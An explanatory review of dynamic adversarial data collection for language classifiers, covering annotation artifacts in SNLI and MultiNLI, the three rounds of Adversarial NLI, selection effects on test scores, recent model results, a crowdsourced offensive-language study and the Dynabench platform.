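# Lessons from dynamic adversarial data collection with humans and models in the loop

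## What is adversarial data collection, and what was it meant to fix?

Dynamic adversarial data collection is a method of building datasets for machine-learning models. People write examples that a current model gets wrong, other people confirm the right answers, and developers retrain the model on the resulting data. The writers then start again with the retrained model. Most of the core experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small classifiers, which sort text into one of a few categories. The method was meant to address two complaints about ordinary datasets. Models were reaching human-level scores on new tests within a year or two, and the same models still failed on simple examples from outside those tests.

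### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). A model receives a premise (also called the context) and a second sentence, the hypothesis, and must decide how the two relate. Suppose the premise is "Maria missed the last train and walked home in the rain." The hypothesis "Maria went home on foot" must then be true, so the label is entailment. "Maria caught the last train" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction. "Maria had left her umbrella at work" may or may not be true, so the label is neutral.

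*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first dataset for this task big enough to train neural networks well. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote a new one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The resulting dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 caption pairs. For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each added a label. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed for 58%.

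Photo captions also helped with the problem that the right label can depend on an unstated assumption. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. With captions, a worker can assume that both sentences describe the same scene. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) then used nearly the same procedure to make MultiNLI, which has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Williams, Nangia and Bowman liked the task because the only hard problem a model has to solve is working out what sentences mean.

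### Annotation artifacts

In 2018 two groups trained natural language inference models on the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Such a model is called a hypothesis-only baseline. Because the correct label depends on both sentences, it should do about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is right 34 to 36% of the time on SNLI and MultiNLI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypothesis's words and word pairs. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the two MultiNLI test sets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural network on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. Researchers still use these baselines;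 *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, trains one on a more recent text encoder.

A hypothesis alone can give away the answer, which Gururangan and colleagues traced to the habits of people who write many sentences quickly for money. To contradict a caption, workers often added "no" or "nobody", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. To write an entailed sentence, they made the premise vaguer, so that a dog became an animal and a guitar an instrument. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason, a purpose or an adjective. This made neutral sentences longer, and half of all SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals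 outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues named such patterns annotation artifacts: traces of how annotators write which predict the label without the reasoning that the task is supposed to test. Poliak and colleagues measured how far a single word $w$ gives away a label $l$ with a simple proportion:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

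With three equally common labels, an uninformative word scores about one third for each. A word that scores 0.9 for contradiction lets a model guess correctly nine times in ten when that word appears. But even the most informative words are fairly rare, so the 67% must come from many small cues combined.

Hypotheses generated by software can also contain clues to the label. On one of the ten datasets, which software had assembled from templates, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result for models that used both sentences. It scored 86.6%, compared with a baseline of 65.4% for always guessing the most common label. Still, the biggest relative gains over this kind of baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs, the hypothesis-only model gained nothing.

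An artifact can inflate test scores without making any individual example wrong. The test set usually comes from the same workers following the same instructions as the training set, so a model that has picked up their habits scores well on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"), then ran three leading NLI models on both. The best model scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. On the MultiNLI test set whose genres match the training data, it scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on Easy and 64.1% on Hard.

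The Hard examples may simply be less typical, and so harder even for a model that uses no shortcuts. An accuracy of 72.7% is also more than twice chance, so the models had learned something beyond giveaway words in the hypothesis, though that could include other shortcuts. In SNLI, for example, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words that also occur in the premise, against 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect cues like this, which depend on comparing the two sentences. A better check on a model is an out-of-distribution test, which uses data gathered in a different way from the training data.

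Gururangan and colleagues doubted that deleting the easy examples would solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. Among other things, they suggested using a system that flags examples built on overused tricks as people write them.

### The loop

Meanwhile, classifiers got much better. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced a network that first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text and then needs only one extra output layer and some further training for a task such as NLI. It reached 86.7% on MultiNLI. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) found that BERT was undertrained, and made a stronger model by retraining it with better settings and more data. Models used up the room for improvement on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, about a year after its release in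 2018.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, proposed to deal with both the shortcuts and the short lives of tests by putting a model in the loop, meaning that annotators see its predictions while they write and try to fool it. Stripped of the details of any one project, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write. An annotator gets a premise and a target label, say contradiction, and writes a hypothesis that deserves the label but that the model will misjudge.
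2. Show the prediction. The model classifies the new pair at once, and the annotator sees the result. If the model was right, the annotator tries again, up to some limit.
3. Check the label. Other people label the pairs that the model seemed to get wrong. Until they do, a "model error" is only a disagreement between the model and one writer, and the writer may be the one who is mistaken. The share of submitted examples that the model gets wrong and whose label these people confirm is the verified error rate.
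4. Retrain. Developers keep some of the confirmed errors as a test set, add other new examples to the training data, and train a new model.
5. Repeat, with the new model as the opponent.

Each cycle of writing, checking and retraining is called a round. This process might help with artifacts such as the link between negation and contradiction. If a model has learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction, it will correctly label a lazy contradiction that uses the word. The annotator then earns no bonus and has to try something else, although that could be a different trick.

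In standard collection, which produced SNLI and MultiNLI, annotators write with no model in the loop. In static adversarial collection, they write against a model that never changes. In dynamic adversarial collection, developers retrain the model between rounds, so a weakness that earned annotators bonuses in round one may be gone by round three. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) compares separate training sets for the three methods, which helps distinguish the benefit of updating the model from the benefit of using any adversary or simply collecting more data.

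### Filtering, active learning and the forerunners

Adversarial filtering, unlike adversarial data collection, happens after the examples are written. For *SWAG* (2018), Zellers, Bisk and colleagues built multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. They had a language model generate 1,023 wrong endings for each description, trained classifiers to spot wrong endings by style alone, and repeatedly replaced the endings that were easy to spot with harder ones. People checked the questions only after the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to near chance. A later method, AFLite, from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), filters an existing dataset by removing examples that show artifacts. Neither method has a writer react to a model's prediction, so the filter can only choose from existing material.

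Usage of the term varies, and Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also count Adversarial NLI and its successor platform Dynabench as adversarial filtering. Their objection to all such methods is that a test built from one model's failures can leave out everything that model already does well, even skills essential to the task. A new model can also score higher by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test lacks the examples that would expose the new ones. This argument is about test sets and leaves open whether the same examples are good to train on.

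In active learning, an algorithm picks which examples from an unlabelled pool people should label next, most often the ones the model is least certain about. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 labels, it reached 81% accuracy when it chose the posts by uncertainty and 73% when it chose them at random. In another variant, the algorithm generates its own examples, but when researchers tried this with handwriting, many of the images contained no recognizable character, so people could not label them.

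Selecting examples by a model's uncertainty tends to miss the mistakes it makes confidently. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost looked for these mistakes by paying Mechanical Turk workers to find web pages that a classifier misjudged, with a higher reward when the classifier was more confident. For hate speech, the classifier misjudged 27% of the submitted pages, compared with 9% of a conventional sample spread evenly across confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. Attenberg and colleagues did not retrain the deployed classifiers, and they warned that training too heavily on a model's biggest mistakes could be catastrophic. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017), Ettinger, Rao and colleagues reported on a contest in which teams of "breakers" edited film reviews to make other teams' systems fail, for instance by changing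 "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Each system got one sentence right and the other wrong in 24% to 29% of the pairs of original and edited sentences. These systems were not retrained either, and the organizers found some of the breakers' labels questionable.

*Mastering the Dungeon* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) did use repeated rounds of data collection and retraining. In its game, Mechanical Turker Descent, workers taught a virtual dragon to follow written commands. Each worker's examples trained a separate dragon, the dragons competed on the other workers' examples, and all the data went into a common pool after every round. After five rounds, the resulting model got 41.8% of test commands right, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on examples from standard collection at the same total cost. Little of that gain came from workers seeing what the model could already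 do. In a version with a fixed number of examples per worker, removing the model's feedback lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 40.2% to 38.6%. The game also gave workers no reason to write the hardest possible examples, since an example too hard to learn from would not improve their own dragon. Adversarial NLI, which credits both 2017 projects, instead pays workers for examples that the model gets wrong.

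### From classifiers to preference training

Today's language models write whole responses, and developers shape these responses partly through preference training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic version as a system of three parts. The language model in training is the policy, a rule for producing responses to prompts. For a prompt $x$ the policy produces two responses, and a person or another model judges which is better; this judgement is a preference label. Developers then train a reward model on many such labels to give each response a score $r$, usually so that

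$$P(y^+ \text{ is preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The further apart the scores, the surer the predicted preference. Finally the policy trains to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the preference labels directly.

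A prompt that the policy already handles well is mostly a waste, because a preference label adds little information when both responses are good. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) argues that in reinforcement learning generally, mastered prompts contribute little, prompts far beyond the policy's ability often contribute nothing useful, and the productive prompts in between change as the policy improves. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), a second model compares the policy's own responses to decide which prompts to make harder by adding requirements. Results were worse when the choice was based on a larger model's responses, even though more of the prompts got extra requirements (47% against 28%). *Kimi-Dev* (2025) adds 500 programming problems every 100 training steps, all of which the current model has failed in 16 out of 16 attempts, but a computer can check the answers to these problems, so they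 need no preference labels.

Some evidence suggests that selecting training examples carefully helps, and that examples can be too difficult. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selects the tenth of prompts on which preferences between responses vary most. Training on human labels for only those prompts gave a win rate of 37.0% on a standard comparison, slightly above the best result with the full dataset, 36.5%. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites evidence that overly difficult preference examples can hinder training.

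A weakness-targeted preference prompt is one that someone chooses or writes because the current policy responds badly to it, and then uses to collect preference labels. This resembles dynamic adversarial collection because people or programs search for the failures of a model in the loop, and the target changes with each update. But an NLI writer supplies a problem with an answer that other people can confirm, while a preference prompt comes with no answer, and its label may only rank one poor response above another. This raises the question of how much of what the older experiments found about fooling small classifiers, good and bad, we should expect to hold for prompts aimed at a policy's weaknesses.

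## What did the three rounds of Adversarial NLI show?

Nie and colleagues ran the loop three times in 2019. Their dataset, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), has about 163,000 training examples and a separate test set for each round. Training RoBERTa on all of the training examples roughly doubled its accuracy on the test sets from rounds 2 and 3, and hardly changed its accuracy on MultiNLI. But these results are easy to overinterpret, because every test example had already fooled a particular kind of model.

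### From passage to test example

Qualified Mechanical Turk workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a short passage and one of three target labels for the hypothesis: "definitely correct" given the passage, "definitely incorrect", or neither. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability that the model gave to each label, so workers could tell how close a failed attempt had come. Workers had five tries per passage in round 1 and ten in the later rounds. A worker who fooled the model also wrote a short explanation of the mistake.

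One passage from round 1 is about Kota Ramakrishna Karanth, an Indian lawyer and politician who was the elder brother of a noted novelist. The worker, whose target label was neutral, wrote that Karanth "has a brother who was a novelist and a politician". BERT predicted entailment. The passage mentions a brother, a novelist and a politician, but the politician is Karanth, and the passage doesn't say whether his brother was one too. The worker gave the same reason for the neutral label.

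Two other workers then labelled the pair. One chose neutral and the other chose entailment, as BERT had, so a third worker broke the tie by choosing neutral. This confirmed the example, which went into the round's development set, which researchers use to compare models before the final test. Workers earned a bonus for each confirmed error. When two checkers agreed on a label other than the writer's, their label replaced it and the example could only go into the training data. Nie and colleagues discarded examples on which nobody agreed.

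ANLI's development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors, but its training set also includes failed attempts to fool the model. The published error rates and set sizes imply that only about 10,000 of the 163,000 training examples, or 6%, are confirmed errors. Most of the rest are hypotheses that the model judged correctly and that nobody checked.

### The opponents and the rounds

The target model in round 1 was BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For round 2, Nie and colleagues switched to RoBERTa and added the round 1 examples and an NLI version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to the training data. For round 3, they added the round 2 examples.

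In rounds 2 and 3, the opponent was an ensemble of RoBERTa models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The system picked one at random for each turn, so a worker could not reliably reuse a trick that fooled one model unless it also fooled the others.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 | 1,000 |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 | 19,920 |
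| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| Tries per passage, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per confirmed error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |

Almost one submission in five was a confirmed model error in round 1, compared with one in twelve in round 2. Nie and colleagues treat a falling error rate as a sign of a better model, as long as the workers stay equally good and the passages equally hard. But between the two rounds the network changed, the training data gained other examples besides the adversarial ones, the pay went up and the limit on tries doubled. The higher limit alone could lower the error rate, because a passage on which the model is hard to fool can produce ten failed attempts instead of five.

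Round 3 kept the network and the limit but changed the texts. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles and passages from an older NLI dataset. The overall error rate rose slightly. Because the texts changed, the fairest comparison is between round 2 and the Wikipedia part of round 3. Between these, the error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9% and the mean number of tries rose from 6.4 to 7.4, but the time per confirmed error barely changed. This is a modest improvement for a model trained on 45,000 more adversarial examples, and the workers and their pay may also have changed. The three rounds therefore don't isolate the effect of each retraining.

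### What training on the data did

The table below gives the main accuracy scores, all from 2019, in per cent. Chance accuracy on the ANLI test sets is 33%. An asterisk marks the model the workers were attacking when they wrote that test set. The MultiNLI column covers the genres that match MultiNLI's training data.

| Network and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
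| BERT: SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0* | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT: the same, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT: the same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT: the same, plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa: SNLI and MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3* | 22.0 | 90.9 |
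| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER and rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4* | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa: the same, plus FEVER and all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

Training on all the data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 47.6% to 73.8% on the round 1 test set, from 25.4% to 48.9% on round 2, and from 22.1% to 44.4% on round 3. Its MultiNLI score changed by 0.2 points, and BERT's fell by about one. That is reassuring, because ANLI's passages look little like SNLI's photo captions, and training on them could have made the model forget what it had learned from the older examples. Some of the gain came from non-adversarial data, since FEVER alone, which also draws on encyclopedia text, accounts for about 6 of the 26 points RoBERTa gained on round 1.

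Some of the gain also depends on who wrote the test examples. Nie and colleagues reserved a group of workers whose examples appear in the test sets but never in the training data. RoBERTa trained on all the data scored 53.7% over the three test sets and 49.7% on the reserved workers' examples. BERT scored 49.3% and 44.2%. Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible, which seems to understate them. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI showed no such gap, scoring 31.1% overall and 31.4% on the reserved workers' examples. The gap appeared after training on ANLI, most likely because the models picked up some habits of the writers they trained on. RoBERTa gained 22.6 points overall and 18.3 on the reserved workers' examples, so most of the improvement carries over to new people doing the same job.

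### The case for data efficiency

Adding data usually helps, so Nie and colleagues also ran a comparison with the amount of data held fixed. They trained one RoBERTa model on all 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI examples, and another on the same number of examples, with about 163,000 of them replaced by ANLI's training set. The swap raised accuracy on the three ANLI development sets from 48.0% to 73.3%, from 24.8% to 42.4%, and from 31.1% to 40.5%. Accuracy on SNLI went from 93.2% to 93.3%, and on MultiNLI it stayed at 90.8%. A smaller version of the experiment gave similar results, with accuracy after the swap 0.2 points lower on SNLI and 0.5 points higher on MultiNLI. They concluded that adversarial data is more efficient than data from standard collection.

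The experiment supports a weaker claim. Scores on ANLI's own development sets were bound to rise, because the swapped-in data covers the same kinds of passage and comes from the same procedure. There was no control group of workers writing ordinary hypotheses about the same passages, so the experiment can't show how much the model in the loop contributed. The swap did not lower scores on SNLI and MultiNLI, but the 163,000 standard examples it removed may have added very little to the other 780,000. Training a third model on just those 780,000 would have tested this.

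A RoBERTa model trained only on ANLI gives better evidence that the data is useful beyond its own tests. It scored 86.3% on MultiNLI, about as well as BERT did after training on all of SNLI and MultiNLI. Part of this result is due to RoBERTa being a stronger network, since it reached 90.8% when trained on those two datasets. Still, the model learned the general task from a dataset less than a fifth as large, which people had written for a different purpose.

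### A test that the attacked model has to fail

Nie and colleagues built the round 1 test set from examples that this BERT model got wrong, so its score of 0.0% was guaranteed and is not an experimental finding. This selection effect also influences other models' scores.

Suppose the workers attack a model $f$, and we then test some other model $g$. Write $x$ for a passage and its hypothesis, and $y$ for the correct label. The test set keeps only examples where $f$ was wrong, so the accuracy of $g$ on it is

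$$P\big(g(x) = y \,\mid\, f(x) \neq y\big)$$

This score is zero if $g$ is the same model as $f$. Otherwise it depends on both how good $g$ is at the task and how much its mistakes overlap with those of $f$, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. Two equally good models can get very different scores if one of them is closely related to $f$, the model that the workers attacked.

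The RoBERTa ensembles scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the rounds written against them. The scores were above zero because each example had to fool only the ensemble member in use at the time, and other members sometimes got it right. Both scores are well below chance, so the members mostly fail on the same examples. Nie and colleagues reasonably infer that the workers had found weaknesses common to that type of model, not just quirks of one training run.

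Retraining looks more effective than it is because the round 1 test set contains only examples that BERT originally got wrong. Training on round 1 data raised BERT's accuracy on that set from 0.0% to 44.2%, but no change to the model could have lowered a score of zero. RoBERTa scored 47.6% on the same set without any adversarial training, so switching models helped slightly more than training BERT on 17,000 new examples.

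Adversarial collection also distorts comparisons between networks. Trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, RoBERTa beat BERT by 4 points on MultiNLI. But it trailed BERT by 3.5 points on round 2 and almost 7 on round 3, the two rounds in which annotators tried to fool RoBERTa. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa did no better than BERT on those two test sets.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for the same effect in a wider range of models, all trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored around chance, and only the largest versions of the newer DeBERTa did better. The large RoBERTa model scored well below chance, although it was one of the stronger models on ordinary tests. Unlike the models the workers had tried to fool, it had not been trained on FEVER or round 1. This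 suggests that the weakness comes largely from RoBERTa's original training on unlabelled text and persists when the later training data changes.

Phang and colleagues advise against using the attacked model to measure how hard an adversarial test is. They also warn that ANLI has only two attacked networks, too few for firm conclusions. Still, networks that nobody had attacked also did no better than guessing, so the examples were hard in general, and the selection effect made them harder still for RoBERTa.

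### Do earlier rounds help on later ones?

If adversarial training makes a model more robust, training on data from one round should help it against the attacks of the next. BERT is a better test of this than RoBERTa, which was the target in rounds 2 and 3. Adding round 1 data to BERT's training set raised its score on round 2 from 28.9% to 32.6%, and then adding round 2 data raised its score on round 3 from 29.3% to 33.4%.

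These gains are small. With about a thousand test examples, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, and both gains only bring BERT up to chance. Adding data from the test's own round raised scores far more, by 12.6 points on round 2 and 12.7 on round 3. The largest gain from another round's data was on round 1, where adding the later round 2 data raised BERT's score by 13 points, perhaps because round 2 had almost three times as many examples about the same kind of Wikipedia passage.

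Selection also makes the round 2 test understate the value of round 1 data for any model, including BERT. The model that workers tried to fool in round 2 had already trained on round 1. If that training taught it to handle some type of example, workers who tried that type in round 2 mostly failed, and their attempts never reached the test set. The test therefore leaves out much of what round 1 was good for, so the results don't show that earlier rounds are nearly useless against later attacks. BERT is also not a fully neutral subject, since RoBERTa is a retrained version of the same design and probably shares some of its mistakes.

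The verified error rate avoids the first of these problems because it counts every submission, including those the model got right. But the only fairly clean comparison using that rate is the drop from 8.1% to 6.9%. The 2019 results are compatible with a modest benefit from one round to the next but give little support for a large one.

### Where the dataset stands in 2026

Language models that generate text did badly on ANLI at first. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) noted that GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, scored not much above chance. In November 2024, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families. The larger ones scored far above a BERT model trained for the task, but none of the six got above 70% on the round 3 development set, even with worked examples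 in the prompt. Madaan and colleagues also found that among major language model release papers, only GPT-3's reported a score on any NLI test, which helps explain why results for leading models are scarce.

The broadest recent comparison, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026), tested eight language models on the three ANLI test sets and MultiNLI without training them on either dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the three ANLI rounds averaged.

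| Model | ANLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |

The 2019 RoBERTa model, which was trained on ANLI, averaged 56.1% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it again. Seven years later, the dataset is much easier for the best of these models, but they still have room to improve on it.

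ANLI also still separates large models from small ones. Of the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data, the larger leads by 10 points on ANLI but by only half a point on MultiNLI. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) found a similar gap on round 3 in the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families, using macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. With no examples in the prompt, the smaller model of each pair scored between 45.5 and 47.0 and the larger between 60.0 and 61.5. The best result with examples was 66.8.

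The scores are harder to trust as a ranking across developers. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored nearly 14 points higher than the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All the models except Grok 4.7 had to answer in one word with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Grok 4.7 cannot run without that reasoning, and it answered only 400 questions per task. Some models also favoured one label regardless of the question; DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of the MultiNLI questions. A low score may partly reflect a poor fit with the format.

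The remaining errors do not show that these models cannot do natural language inference. The same eight models scored between 93% and 100% on new pairs, most of them based on Wikipedia text from after September 2026, although Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only pairs whose labels their volunteers agreed on. Wrong labels in ANLI explain a little of the difference. A linguist who reviewed the development sets for Williams and colleagues in 2020 rejected 2% to 3% of the labels. A few other labels are out of date. In one pair from round 2, the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders*, the title of a 1978 film and its 2004 remake, is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label, entailment, was right in 2019, but the films are now 48 and 22 years old.

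Models might also have seen the test during training. Outsiders can partly check this for the OLMo models, because their developer publishes the training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the text used for the previous OLMo version. They found material from over 70% of the passages in rounds 1 and 2, as expected for passages from Wikipedia, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain much of OLMo's score. Outsiders can't run the same search for models whose training data is secret.

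The order of difficulty has lasted too. With a correction for the labels it favours, OLMo 3 32B scores 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3, although no worker wrote examples against it. But rounds 2 and 3, which targeted RoBERTa, are still especially hard for RoBERTa compared with a newer model. Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, trained a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters on ANLI and got 70.4%, 57.2% and 55.3%. RoBERTa's published 2019 scores were 3 points higher on round 1, but 8 and 11 points lower on rounds 2 and 3. When Boufouss and colleagues trained RoBERTa themselves, it did worse than in 2019 on every round, and it trailed Qwen by 12 points on round 1 and about 20 on rounds 2 and 3. These are single training runs, and a newer network may just be better at harder examples, but the pattern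 is what we would expect from selecting examples that RoBERTa got wrong.

None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. ANLI is probably of limited use for comparing the strongest systems, since an open model with 27 billion parameters gets three quarters of the answers right without reasoning.

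## What did Dynabench add, and did repeated rounds make models harder to fool?

Nie and colleagues had no control group of workers who wrote examples without trying to fool a model, and too much changed between their rounds to isolate the effect of retraining. A project on offensive language from the same year handled both problems better. Dynabench, a website that Facebook (now Meta) opened in September 2020, then let researchers run the loop on other tasks. Dynabench projects on hate speech and sentiment give further but weaker evidence on whether each round makes a model harder to fool.

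### A control group

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to recognize offensive messages in conversation. They first trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the model marked as safe. After collecting 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. From round 2 onwards, a message had to fool both the original model and the newest one.

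For comparison, workers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no model to fool. Dinan and colleagues mixed each collection with ordinary small talk, using nine safe messages for every offensive one. They then trained models on each mixture and the Wikipedia comments.

They report F1 scores for the offensive class. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the model flags:

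$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A model that catches no offensive messages scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The table compares the original model with the two final ones.

| Test set | Wikipedia comments only | Plus standard data | Plus adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
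| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0.0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Standard, all rounds | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

Every adversarial message had to fool the original model, so that model's zeros were guaranteed. For the same reason, the model retrained after round 1 scores zero on the round 2 test, and the model retrained after round 2 scores zero on the round 3 test, though the table omits both scores. The two final models' scores were not predetermined in this way, because no worker saw their predictions while writing these messages.

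The adversarial model scores 26 points higher than the standard model on the adversarial tests and 4 points lower on the standard test. We would expect each model to do best on the kind of message it trained on, so a more useful comparison is how much each kind of data helped with the other kind of test. Adversarial data raised the score on the standard test by almost 16 points, compared with 20 for standard data. Standard data helped much less on the adversarial tests, especially once the attacks had become subtle. Of the 100 offensive messages in the round 3 test, the standard model caught 8 and the adversarial model caught 50.

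The two collections are the same size, but the adversarial one took more effort. Judging by the workers' success rates, its 3,000 messages took about 10,000 attempts. Still, spending that effort on more standard data probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since going from 2,000 to 3,000 standard examples raised the overall adversarial score only from 41.7 to 41.8.

The adversarial messages also differed from the standard ones in content. A list of common obscenities matched 18% of the standard messages but 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones in each round. The word "not" appeared in 3% of standard messages and in nearly 10% of adversarial messages from round 3. In a blind comparison of 100 messages of each kind, the adversarial ones relied more often on figurative language and knowledge of the world.

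The adversarial model did get worse at its original task. On the Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 82% to 86% but precision fell from 85% to 71%, so the share of false alarms among the comments it flagged almost doubled. This is probably because workers looked only for offensive messages that the model missed, never for harmless ones that it flagged. The safe examples were easy small talk, so the new data probably included few harmless comments that looked suspicious.

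### How Dynabench works

Meta AI researchers argued in the launch announcement, *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), that how easily people fool a model is a better sign of its quality than its score on a fixed test. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues describe the browser-based system they built to measure this. A person picks a task, reads a text if the task has one, and writes an example. The model responds at once with a probability for each label, and the writer can ask to see which words most influenced the prediction. The writer can then explain why the label is right and why the model failed or might have failed. Other people check the examples that fooled the model.

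Each task has an owner, a researcher who chooses the texts and one or more target models. Owners can invite volunteers through the website or connect paid Mechanical Turk workers to the same system. The platform opened with four tasks, and these were the totals in 2021:

| Task | What the model must do | Rounds | Examples | Verified error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Relate a hypothesis to a text | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
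| Question answering | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment | Label a text positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | Decide whether a text attacks a protected group | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and target models differ. The definition of an error also varies. In question answering, for example, a model fails when its answer shares too few words with the worker's. The 33% rate for natural language inference is also puzzling, because Adversarial NLI supplies nearly all of those examples and its verified error rates were between 8% and 18%. The higher figure may cover only the newer fourth round.

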